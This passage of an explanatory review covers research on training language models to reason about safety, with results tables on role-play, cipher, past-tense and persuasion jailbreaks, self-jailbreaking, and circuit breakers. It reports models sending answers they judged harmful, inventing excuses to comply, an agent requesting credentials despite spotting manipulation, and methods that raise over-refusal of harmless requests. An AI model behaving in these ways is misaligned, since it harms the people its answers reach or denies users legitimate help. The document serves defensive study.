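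The announcement's main results compare o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. o1 had the best combination of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safety training) and willingness to answer XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words. But o1 was also a different and more capable kind of model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of teaching it the policy. Mowshowitz adds that the jailbreaks in the test targeted models without deliberative alignment, and expects new ones aimed at the reasoning.

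Models trained this way also retain some unsafe behaviour, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to their base models.

### Direct refusals against reasoned refusals

A better test of the idea is to train one copy of a model on direct refusals and another on reasoned refusals to the same harmful requests. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They used the base versions, which had been pretrained but not trained to refuse. They built two datasets, one with 5,000 harmful instructions and 30,000 ordinary ones, and a smaller one with 800 and 2,500. GPT-4o wrote the responses.

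For the first version of each model, GPT-4o answered the harmful instructions with direct refusals. For the second, the researchers put a set of guidelines in front of each instruction. These told GPT-4o to:

- break the problem into steps and consider several approaches;
- stop regularly to reflect on its reasoning;
- give its steps safety scores between 0 and 1;
- find the lowest score at the end and base the final answer on it.

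In one published response, for example, the lowest score is 0.3 and the reasoning concludes that the model should refuse outright.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then checked whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, checked the final answer. The researchers kept the examples that passed, removed the guidelines from them and fine-tuned on what remained, much as OpenAI does, but without reinforcement learning. Their main guidelines describe how to think, while OpenAI's policy sets out what is allowed, so the Llama models learned a procedure for judging harm without a detailed list of rules.

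The table gives attack success rates after training on the larger dataset. All the training requests were plain harmful instructions, so every row except the first shows results for a disguise that was absent from the safety data.

| Test requests | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoned refusals | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
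| Role-play | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, so testing only those would not have shown the difference between them. In the next four rows, reasoning lowered the attack success rate by an average of 45 points for the 8B model and 54 points for the 70B model. Reasoning worked much less well against persuasion, where the 8B model still gave harmful answers to 22 of 50 prompts.

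The cipher prompts resemble OpenAI's example, but they only lead the model to act as if it were communicating in code, so the fall from 58% to zero doesn't show that the model can decode a hidden request. The disguises change how a user frames a question in chat. None of them involves translating, summarising or finishing a program, so the results are only indirect evidence about those formats.

Moving from the smaller dataset to the larger one made the 8B model with direct refusals more vulnerable to role-play (31.5% to 45.5%), the pretended cipher (50.0% to 58.0%) and persuasion (84.0% to 92.0%). It improved only against the past-tense attack. The version with reasoned refusals improved against all four attacks, and its rate for persuasion fell from 72.0% to 44.0%. The result for direct refusals is consistent with the document experiments, where extra refusals of the same kind also failed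 to help. However, harmful instructions made up 24% of the smaller dataset and only 14% of the larger one, so the added helpful examples may explain some of the deterioration.

Both versions were trained on the same harmful instructions, but the reasoned responses contain much more text than the direct refusals. The model also seems to have learned more than safety from the reasoning. With the smaller dataset, the 8B model solved 66.9% of a set of arithmetic word problems after training on reasoned responses, compared with 8.3% after training on direct refusals. Because of these other differences, the experiment doesn't show how much the safety reasoning itself contributed.

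With the larger dataset, the reasoned versions were slightly more capable. The average score on five tests of programming, mathematics and tool use rose from 49.1% to 51.4% for the 8B model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the 70B model. The 8B model with reasoned refusals scored 92% on XSTest, where a higher score means less over-refusal, compared with 95% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The study gives no XSTest score for the version with direct refusals, so it doesn't show whether reasoning increased or reduced over-refusal.

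The benefit was smaller for a model that already had safety training. When the researchers applied their method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rate for past-tense requests fell from 21% to 6%, but the rate for persuasion fell only from 32% to 26%. Two methods that train on internal representations reduced the persuasion rate to 4% or less. On the remaining tests, the original model was already at 2% or below. The large gains in the table therefore come partly from the weak starting point.

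### Why direct refusals might generalize poorly

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a standard inequality from research on how models cope with unfamiliar data:

$$\epsilon_{test}\leq\epsilon_{train}+d(p_{train},p_{test})+\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_{train}$ and $\epsilon_{test}$ are the attack success rates on requests like those in training and on new kinds of requests. The distance $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two groups internally, and $\lambda$ is an error that this training can't remove. A model can learn to refuse plain requests so easily that $\epsilon_{train}$ soon approaches zero. After that, training does little to make the model represent disguised requests like plain ones, and $d$ stays large.

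To illustrate this, the researchers plotted the models' internal representations in two dimensions. In the model with direct refusals, plain harmful requests formed a separate group, but disguised ones were mixed in with harmless requests. In the model with reasoned refusals, almost all the harmful requests were separate from the harmless ones. The plots fit the explanation and the weaker signal of harm that Li and colleagues measured in transformed text. But they give no value for $d$, so they don't test the inequality.

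### What the reasoning needs to contain

Training the model to reason step by step did little by itself against role-play attacks. On the smaller dataset, an 8B model trained with only the general reasoning guideline had an attack success rate of 30.0%, compared with 31.5% after training on direct refusals. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered the rate to 11.0%, and requiring the model to base its answer on the lowest score lowered it to 4.5%. Against the pretended cipher, however, the general guideline alone reduced the rate from 50.0% to 2.5%.

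In one of the role-play failures, a model trained with reflection but without the last guideline described its draft as extremely harmful, gave it a safety score of 0.0 and then sent the harmful answer anyway. This is the second kind of breakdown, in which the model reasons correctly but doesn't follow its reasoning when it answers. The Claude agent that spotted an attempt at manipulation and still requested the credentials failed similarly. The last guideline helps because it makes the model state what its assessment means for the answer.

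The source of the reasoning mattered just as much. When a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote the training examples instead of GPT-4o, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 18.0% of plain harmful requests and 64.0% of past-tense ones. Both rates were higher than after training on direct refusals written by GPT-4o, so replacing refusals with poor reasoning can make a model less safe.

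Additional guidelines on matters such as the user's intent and the role the model was playing repaired much of this damage, lowering the two rates to 2.0% and 34.0%. With GPT-4o as the writer, they lowered the rate for persuasion from 44.0% to 30.0%. Some of these guidelines directly address the weaknesses that the test prompts exploit, so the improvement is less convincing as evidence that the guidelines would help against disguises nobody anticipated.

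An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment* (2025), tested three other base models. Training on reasoned refusals made all three more resistant to role-play and the pretended cipher. On plain harmful requests, Gemma 2 9B was the exception. With the smaller dataset, its attack success rate was 39.0% with reasoning and 30.5% without it. With the larger dataset, the rate was 7.5% with reasoning and 8.5% without it.

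Reasoning training also made the models easier to fix later by adding a guideline to the prompt. In one attack, another model keeps rewriting each harmful request, and the attack counts as a success if any version works. The researchers noticed that most successes relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they wrote a guideline about such roles and placed it before the test prompts. The attack success rate fell from 68.0% to 14.0% for the reasoning-trained 8B model and from 58.0% to 4.0% for the 70B one. With the same guideline, the rate for models trained on direct refusals stayed at 96.0% for the 8B model and fell only from 94.0% to 84.0% for the 70B one.

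This shows that a model trained to reason can use a new rule without retraining. A developer who discovers a failure in, say, translation tasks might be able to respond with a paragraph of instructions while collecting better training data. The researchers had already seen the attacks, though, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle an unexpected one.

### The best-of-N test and its weakness

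A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in a new format because it can't recognise the harm, or because it can recognise the harm but doesn't act on it. Wang and colleagues use best-of-N sampling to argue for the second explanation. For each harmful prompt, they randomly sampled $N$ responses from the model and counted the attack as a failure if at least one was safe.

On this measure, the models with direct refusals looked much safer. With 64 samples instead of one standard response, the 8B model's attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 5.0% for role-play, from 58.0% to 16.5% for the pretended cipher, from 50.0% to 20.0% for the past tense, and from 92.0% to 32.0% for persuasion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety, but refusal training doesn't lead it to use that knowledge consistently.

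The difficulty is that choosing the safest of many responses flatters any model. If the probability of a safe response to a prompt is $q$, and the samples are independent, the probability that all $N$ are harmful is

$$(1-q)^N$$

If a model gives a harmful response 95% of the time, then $q=0.05$. With 64 samples, the formula gives an apparent failure rate of $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, even though a user who asks once will almost always get a harmful answer. The safe response may also not reflect any knowledge of safety, because a confused or irrelevant reply can pass the classifier. A useful control would be to run the same test on a model trained only on helpful examples, to see how far its rate falls without refusal training.

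The persuasion results suggest that the knowledge was often missing or very hard to reach. If the model had an 8% chance of responding safely to every persuasion prompt, matching the original attack success rate of 92%, then 64 samples per prompt should have left less than 1% of the prompts without a safe response. Instead, 32% (16 of 50) had none. The model evidently responded safely fairly often to some prompts and almost never to others.

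GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning, so reasoned refusals may have succeeded by teaching the Llama models new ways to recognise harm as well as better use of what they already knew. Results were poor when DeepSeek's model wrote the reasoning, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered a good deal.

The test is more informative about what further training could achieve. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows, so an occasional safe response gives it something to reward. Wang and colleagues make this point and suggest using the guidelines to help score responses. The test is a poor guide to safety in use, because a user can ask repeatedly and keep the most harmful answer. If a model responds safely 95% of the time and its samples are independent, it has about a 96% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 64 attempts.

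### Policy reasoning written by several agents

Good reasoning examples are expensive if a strong reasoning model has to write them. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, instead used several agents based on Mixtral 8x22B, an ordinary open model. Their method, AIDSAFE, gives the agents five short policies on subjects such as fraud, physical harm and being helpful.

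One agent lists the innocent and malicious intentions that might be behind a request. Two agents then take turns correcting and extending an initial draft of the reasoning and response until they agree or reach a limit. Another agent then removes steps that are repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies. An automatic grader scored how well the reasoning followed the policies on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.27, compared with 3.85 for reasoning that Mixtral wrote in a single pass.

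Kumarage and colleagues produced 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones this way and used 90% of them for training. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, and Qwen2.5 7B, which did. For comparison, they trained the same models on the source datasets' original answers, which contain no reasoning. In the table, higher numbers are better.

| Model | Training | Safe responses, requests from real users | Safe responses, jailbreak prompts | XSTest questions answered | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
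|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 31.0% | 51.1% | 98.8% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Original answers | 33.5% | 67.0% | 87.6% | 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Policy reasoning | 86.0% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 95.5% | 72.8% | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original answers | 59.4% | 59.5% | 98.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Policy reasoning | 96.5% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 60.5% |

The researchers made the jailbreak prompts by applying 12 known templates to more than 300 harmful requests, and they did not train on such prompts. Like Wang and colleagues, they found that training a model to reason about plain requests also helped it handle disguised ones. This result is more credible because two teams got it with different models, data and safety classifiers.

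However, the comparison with the original answers exaggerates the contribution of reasoning. Those answers come from an existing dataset, while Mixtral wrote new answers along with its reasoning, so the two training sets also differ in answer quality. Training on the original answers made Qwen less safe, which suggests that they were a poor basis for comparison.

A third set of examples contained policy reasoning that a single Mixtral model wrote without deliberation. Models trained on it were similarly safe but refused many more harmless requests, so the discussion between agents seems to have mainly reduced over-refusal. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that less complete reasoning led the models to overfit to superficial features of the policies.

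Training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on knowledge questions by 15 points and raised its refusal rate on XSTest from 0.8% to 6.4%. Accuracy fell even more with the original answers, so fine-tuning itself probably caused much of the drop. Qwen was already about as safe on requests from real users before this training, so a developer would have to decide whether better resistance to jailbreaks was worth the lower accuracy and extra refusals.

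The researchers also tried to create pairs of good and bad reasoning for DPO, but the trained Mistral model followed the policies in both the preferred and the rejected examples. They had to use another agent to give the model misleading beliefs before its reasoning was flawed enough to use as the rejected examples. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in the public preference datasets they checked, where the "rejected" label often did not mean that a response was unsafe.

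### Safety reasoning in agent tasks

All these safety tests used chat prompts. Wang and colleagues also measured how well the models used tools, and reasoning raised accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6% for the 8B model and from 75.6% to 81.8% for the 70B model. But these tests used ordinary function calls, so they show that reasoning didn't interfere with legitimate tasks, not whether the models would refuse harmful ones.

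The agent training by Loye and colleagues comes closer, since they penalised a model for leaving its final reasoning empty and scored its tool calls for safety. But their main comparisons were of training methods and reward rules, and don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

An agent would also need to reason differently from a chatbot. In the training examples described here, the model reads one request, considers it and answers. When a tool result reveals a problem partway through a task, an agent has to recall the relevant rule and apply it before making the next call. Training examples that place all the reasoning at the start give it no practice at this.

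## Whether the written reasoning is what stops harmful answers

Models trained on safety reasoning usually give fewer harmful answers than models trained on direct refusals. The reasoning they write before each answer may not be the cause, because training changes the whole model and could make refusals more likely whatever the model writes. The benefit also may not extend to task formats that weren't in the training data.

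### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning starts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Only GPT-OSS-20B is known to have been trained with deliberative alignment. The study used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and several thousand harmless prompts that look harmful. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

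The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the final outcome from the model's internal representation at the first token of its reasoning. Depending on the model, this classifier ranked a refusal above a compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance. So the internal representation already contains a good deal of information about the outcome when the model has read the prompt and written almost nothing.

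This doesn't prove that the reasoning is idle. As Ri and colleagues acknowledge, some prompts are so clear that the right response is obvious from the start. They therefore cut each piece of reasoning off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each point. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

Disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. It would average 0.875 if the answers were chosen by coin toss. After only 20% of the reasoning, it was already below 0.2 in every model, roughly the level reached when 5% of the answers differ from the rest. But if the model answers directly from the shortened reasoning, this measure would miss cases where later reasoning changes all eight answers together.

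To test whether the written reasoning affects refusals, the researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, reasoning made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to answer either kind. Reasoning did not make any model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

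The researchers also looked for turning points, where the reasoning switched from favouring refusal to favouring compliance or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of the samples contained one, and 71% to 92% of these turns had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed, so a turn in the same direction could hardly have had a measurable effect. Of the turns that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer in the direction the text implied. Real deliberation seems to occur only rarely in these models.

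Other comparisons with reasoning on and off give conflicting results. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts and found that turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. *SafeRBench* (2025) also used Qwen3 and found that reasoning increased the risk in the smallest and largest models but reduced it in mid-sized ones. The two studies used different prompts and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

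Most of this evidence concerns general reasoning ability, not safety reasoning. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a generic instruction to think step by step also produced only small changes, in both directions. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is the most relevant to deliberative alignment. Its reasoning reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal.

### How the opening sentence can settle the answer

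There is also direct evidence that the written reasoning affects the outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. In all four models, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning varied much less than answers that followed different pieces, which would not be expected if the reasoning made no difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was fixed.

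The researchers then looked for the point in the reasoning that settled the outcome, using 32 prompts per model for which the outcome clearly depended on the reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often settled it. For one prompt, one opening led to refusal in all 15 samples, while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome emerged more gradually, which is closer to what deliberation should look like. Because the researchers chose prompts that were sensitive to the reasoning, the results give little indication of how often reasoning determines the outcome.

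These findings are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. The prompt largely determines most outcomes. On the remaining prompts the reasoning makes a difference, but often because the model continues in the direction of its opening rather than weighing the request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly found that the reasoning of four current models rarely became harmful, but when it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

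Some models do not settle early on whether to refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) measured an internal signal of refusal throughout the reasoning. In models with poor safety scores, the signal dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

### Self-jailbreaking

Reasoning can also supply a justification for complying that the user never gave. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in models trained on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. When asked for a strategy for stealing customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and answered. Other models assumed that a harmful question was hypothetical or meant for a story.

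On 313 plainly harmful prompts, the original models had attack success rates below 5%, while the versions trained to reason had rates of 60% to 95%. Self-jailbreaking explains only part of this increase, since it preceded between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers. The trained models could still recognize harmful requests. They classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe when asked directly, and their reasoning mentioned the harm in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases.

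To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped one model whenever it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences moved the model's internal representation towards compliance and away from a perception of harm, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. This comparison measured only internal signals, but in a separate test of final answers, pushing the representation back towards a perception of harm after an excuse made refusals more common.

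A small amount of safety training largely fixed the problem in s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. Yong and Bach repeated that training from the original Qwen model, adding examples from STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 answers that reason from safety policies. With 50 of these examples, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and did as well as before on science and mathematics. As with the 81 refusals that changed the behaviour of a computer-use agent, the examples probably worked by preserving an ability the model already had. Fifty examples might do much less for a model that had never learned to refuse.

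The retrained model still wrote self-jailbreaking excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but refused anyway. This suggests that the examples lowered its general tendency to comply more than they corrected its reasoning. The researchers' internal measurements also showed lower compliance. The main experiment did not test for over-refusal, so some of the gain could have come from excessive caution.

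### Unsafe answers that resemble the original model

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* investigates the source of the harmful answers that models still give after safety-reasoning training. The researchers trained six ordinary models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on policy-based reasoning from seven reasoning models. When an attack repeatedly rewrote each request, the training lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. Using reasoning from a larger or safer model did not always make the trained model safer.

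When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced a harmful answer also produced safe ones, often more than half the time. To find out how the two kinds of response differed, they ran each response through both the trained model and the original model and compared the internal representations at its last token:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{h_{trained}\cdot h_{original}}{\|h_{trained}\|\,\|h_{original}\|}$$

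The similarity was higher for unsafe responses, where the trained model still processed text much as it had before learning to reason about safety.

This makes it possible to choose among responses without a separate safety classifier, by generating eight and keeping the one with the lowest similarity. On average, this cut attack success rates by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three safety benchmarks, relative to a single response. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Before reinforcement learning, the selection also lowered arithmetic scores by 7.6% and general-knowledge scores by 11.4%, which are considerable drops. On models with ordinary instruction tuning, it changed attack success by less than 3%, so the pattern seems to come from teaching a model to reason.

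The evidence supports the "uncertainty" in the title well, but it gives less support to the attribution to the original model. A similar representation doesn't prove that the original model caused the harmful answer. Training probably changed refusals with long safety reasoning more than most other responses, so choosing the least similar response may simply favour refusals. Tests of arithmetic and general knowledge would not measure how many of those refusals were unnecessary.

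### Safety reasoning in proportion to the request

Training might improve a model's safety reasoning when it is too brief or comes too late to affect the answer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *RAPO* (risk-aware preference optimization) that complicated requests need more safety reasoning than simple ones.

Their argument starts from a simplified model of a prompt. Let $c_0$ be its harmful aim and $c_1$ to $c_k$ the harmless ideas around it:

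$$x_0=\frac{1}{k+1}(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_k)$$

The harmful aim makes up half of the prompt when there is one harmless idea and a tenth when there are nine. Under further simplifying assumptions, the amount of safety reasoning needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. This matches the intuition that a long document or program can hide a harmful purpose, but real language models may not follow the equation.

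Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B fit the idea that written reasoning stops harmful answers. As prompts went from simple to complex, attack success rose from 9% to 58%, and the share of the reasoning that dealt with safety shrank. At every level of complexity, that share was higher before refusals than before harmful answers. The causation could run the other way, because a model that is already going to refuse has little besides safety to write about.

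Training begins with 400 harmful prompts, graded by complexity, and 400 harmless ones. The model learns to open its reasoning with a separate paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then scores that paragraph $s$ and the final response $r$:

$$A=R(s)+G(r)$$

$R(s)$ is 1 if the safety paragraph suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it contains no coherent safety reasoning. $G(r)$ is 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. A correct refusal therefore scores 1 after a shallow paragraph and 2 after a suitable one.

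On Qwen3-8B, RAPO lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 7.4% and on a set of disguised requests from SorryBench from 16.6% to 2.7%. The model answered 90.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 99.2%. WildJailbreak is a favorable test for RAPO, however, because 300 of the harmful training prompts came from the same project.

An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B tested the two rewards separately and together. The opening stage of training lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.9% to 36.1%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 34.4% when only the safety paragraph was rewarded, 22.3% when only the final response was rewarded, and 15.8% when both were. So rewarding good safety reasoning did little unless training also rewarded the right answer. At the end of training, the judge rated only 22% of this model's safety paragraphs adequate, which also suggests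 that good reasoning was not the main reason it refused.

Ri and colleagues trained their own four models with RAPO and got much worse results.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, before | After RAPO | Harmless prompts refused, before | After RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 34.7% | 6.0% | 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 55.4% | 38.5% | 53.4% |
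| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Qwen and Olmo became safer mainly by refusing more requests of all kinds, while Phi and GPT-OSS became worse on both measures. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts and counted any response that was not a refusal as compliance, even if it contained nothing harmful. They also had to adapt the method for Phi and GPT-OSS, so the results for those two models are weaker evidence against the method.

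Their retests of other methods showed much the same pattern. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on safety reasoning that it generated itself, reported that the average harm score of Qwen3-8B fell from 19.57% to 4.50%. In the retest, harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Training on STAR-1, a small dataset from outside OpenAI, had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B and apparently undid much of OpenAI's safety training. Harmful compliance rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, and over-refusal fell from 44.9% to 14.8%.

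### Changing the order of the reasoning

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning models may give harmful answers because they usually restate a problem and then start solving it. Its method, AltTrain, adds a step between the two. After restating the request, the model writes one sentence on whether it is harmful and why, and then either stops or solves the problem.

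The training set has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. For a harmless request $q$, training maximises $\log p(c,a|q)$, where $c$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the answer. For a harmful request, it maximises only $\log p(c|q)$, because the example contains no answer and ends with the conclusion that no further consideration is necessary. Training does not use reinforcement learning.

The table compares AltTrain with STAR-1 and with a method that replaces the reasoning with a fixed refusal statement. Harm is averaged over plain requests and several kinds of jailbreak. R1-7B and R1-8B are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model.

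| Model | Safety training | Harmful responses | Harmless questions refused | Mathematics and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 82.2% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| R1-7B | Fixed refusal | 6.8% | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| R1-7B | STAR-1 | 21.3% | 30.0% | 71.2% |
| R1-7B | AltTrain | 14.3% | 31.6% | 69.5% |
| R1-8B | None | 83.5% | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| R1-8B | Fixed refusal | 10.6% | 18.8% | 54.1% |
| R1-8B | STAR-1 | 17.6% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
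| R1-8B | AltTrain | 4.8% | 14.0% | 59.8% |

The fixed refusal contains no reasoning about the request, yet it removed most of the harmful responses and beat AltTrain on R1-7B. On these tests, then, a model doesn't need to reason about safety to become much safer. But the fixed refusal also made the models worse at solving problems, especially R1-7B. AltTrain's main benefit may be that it avoids this.

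Removing the harmfulness sentence raised harmful responses from 14.3% to 31.5% for R1-7B and from 4.8% to 15.6% for R1-8B, though both rates were still far below those of the untrained models. The balance of the data mattered even more, so the order of the reasoning is only part of the explanation. With no harmless examples, both models refused about 84% of harmless questions. When 500 of the 1,000 examples were harmless, harmful responses went back up to about 73%. Enlarging the dataset to 3,000 examples worked best, with 2.4% of harmless questions refused and harmful response rates of 10.4% and 4.7%.

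### New wordings and new formats

The tests described so far mostly vary the wording of a request. WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT and the other harmful sets contain plain or disguised requests, and none of the studies reports refusals separately for translation, summarising, code and tool use. RAPO's definition of a complex request mentions code completion, encoding and multi-step tasks, but that definition also guided the training, so even separate results for those formats would not test the model on unseen ones.

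The question answering, summarising and multilingual tests behind the generalization claim in AltTrain's abstract use harmless material. They measure whether the model still does these tasks well, so they don't show whether it would refuse to summarise a harmful document. A test with conversations that become harmful over several turns is more relevant, since it at least changes the form of the exchange. In that test, harmful responses fell from 52.5% for the untrained models to 15% after AltTrain, compared with 22.5% after STAR-1.

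Safety reasoning can also be bypassed, even in models trained specifically to use it.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) comes closest to testing an unfamiliar format. It gave models harmful aims either in a single explicit request or as fragments of text that they had to combine. Models responded safely to an average of 100% of explicit requests when there was no other text, and to 95% when the request was in a context of about 64,000 tokens. When they had to infer the aim, the rate was only 52% to 60%, even with no other text.

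The models therefore had little trouble with length alone but a lot of trouble inferring the purpose. The same gap appeared in models that don't write out their reasoning, so written reasoning probably doesn't cause the gap, but it doesn't close it either. This is a bad sign for programming and tool-use tasks, which often require the same kind of inference.

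## Circuit breakers and other training on internal representations

Refusal training and safety reasoning both depend on the model recognising a harmful request, whatever format it comes in. Another group of methods targets the model's internal representations while it processes or writes harmful text. If a given kind of harm always has similar representations, training that disrupts them should block it in every format, including formats missing from the safety data.

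Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version, circuit breakers, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argue that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on how the user obtained that output. If so, developers would need examples of each kind of harmful output, which are far fewer than the requests that might lead to one.

### Representation rerouting step by step

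The usual circuit-breaker method, representation rerouting, needs two sets of text. The harmful set contains short harmful requests and compliant answers, written by a language model without safety restrictions. The retain set contains text the model should keep processing as before. Zou and colleagues filled it with ordinary conversations and questions from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless. For Llama-3-8B, they also added refusals to preserve the model's existing ability to decline many harmful requests.

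This training is also harder when the model already refuses harmful requests, because a harmful request may put it into a refusing state, while the training needs the state that produces harm. The researchers therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests that led to them. This lowered the average attack success rate across six kinds of attack from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays fixed, while the other learns through a small set of added weights. Both read the same text. Let $h$ be the fixed copy's representation at a chosen layer and $h'$ the trainable copy's. On harmful text, training minimises the rerouting loss:

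$$L_s=\max\left(0,\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training therefore turns $h'$ away from $h$ until they are at right angles. The cut-off at zero removes any reward for turning it further.

On retain text, training minimises the distance between the two representations, which keeps harmless behaviour close to the original:

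$$L_r=\|h-h'\|$$

Two numbers are enough to show the calculation, though real representations have thousands. Suppose the fixed copy represents a harmful sentence as $h=(3,4)$, which has length 5. Before training, the other copy's vector $h'$ is the same, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves $h'$ to $(5,0)$, the cosine is $15/25$ and the loss falls to 0.6. At $(4,-3)$ the dot product is $12-12=0$, so the loss is zero. At $(0,-5)$ the cosine is −0.8, but the cut-off keeps the loss at zero.

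Suppose the fixed copy represents a harmless sentence as the vector $(1,2)$, and the trainable copy's vector has drifted to $(1.3,2.4)$. The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$, and training pulls the trainable copy's vector back toward $(1,2)$.

The balance between the losses changes during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$L=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

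For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $T$ to 150. The weight on the rerouting loss falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. With a rerouting loss of 0.6 and a retain loss of 0.5, the halfway total would be $7.5\times0.6+2.5\times0.5=5.75$. The model thus learns to disrupt harmful text first, then repairs the side effects. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

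Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. Refusal training teaches the model a particular reply, but rerouting only disrupts the internal representations that normally lead to the harmful text, so the model may refuse or produce meaningless text.

### Results on two models from 2024

Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B under ten conditions, ranging from plain harmful requests to attacks that alter the model's internal representations. Both models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. In the table, the MT-Bench column rates how well each model follows instructions, out of 10, and the last column averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

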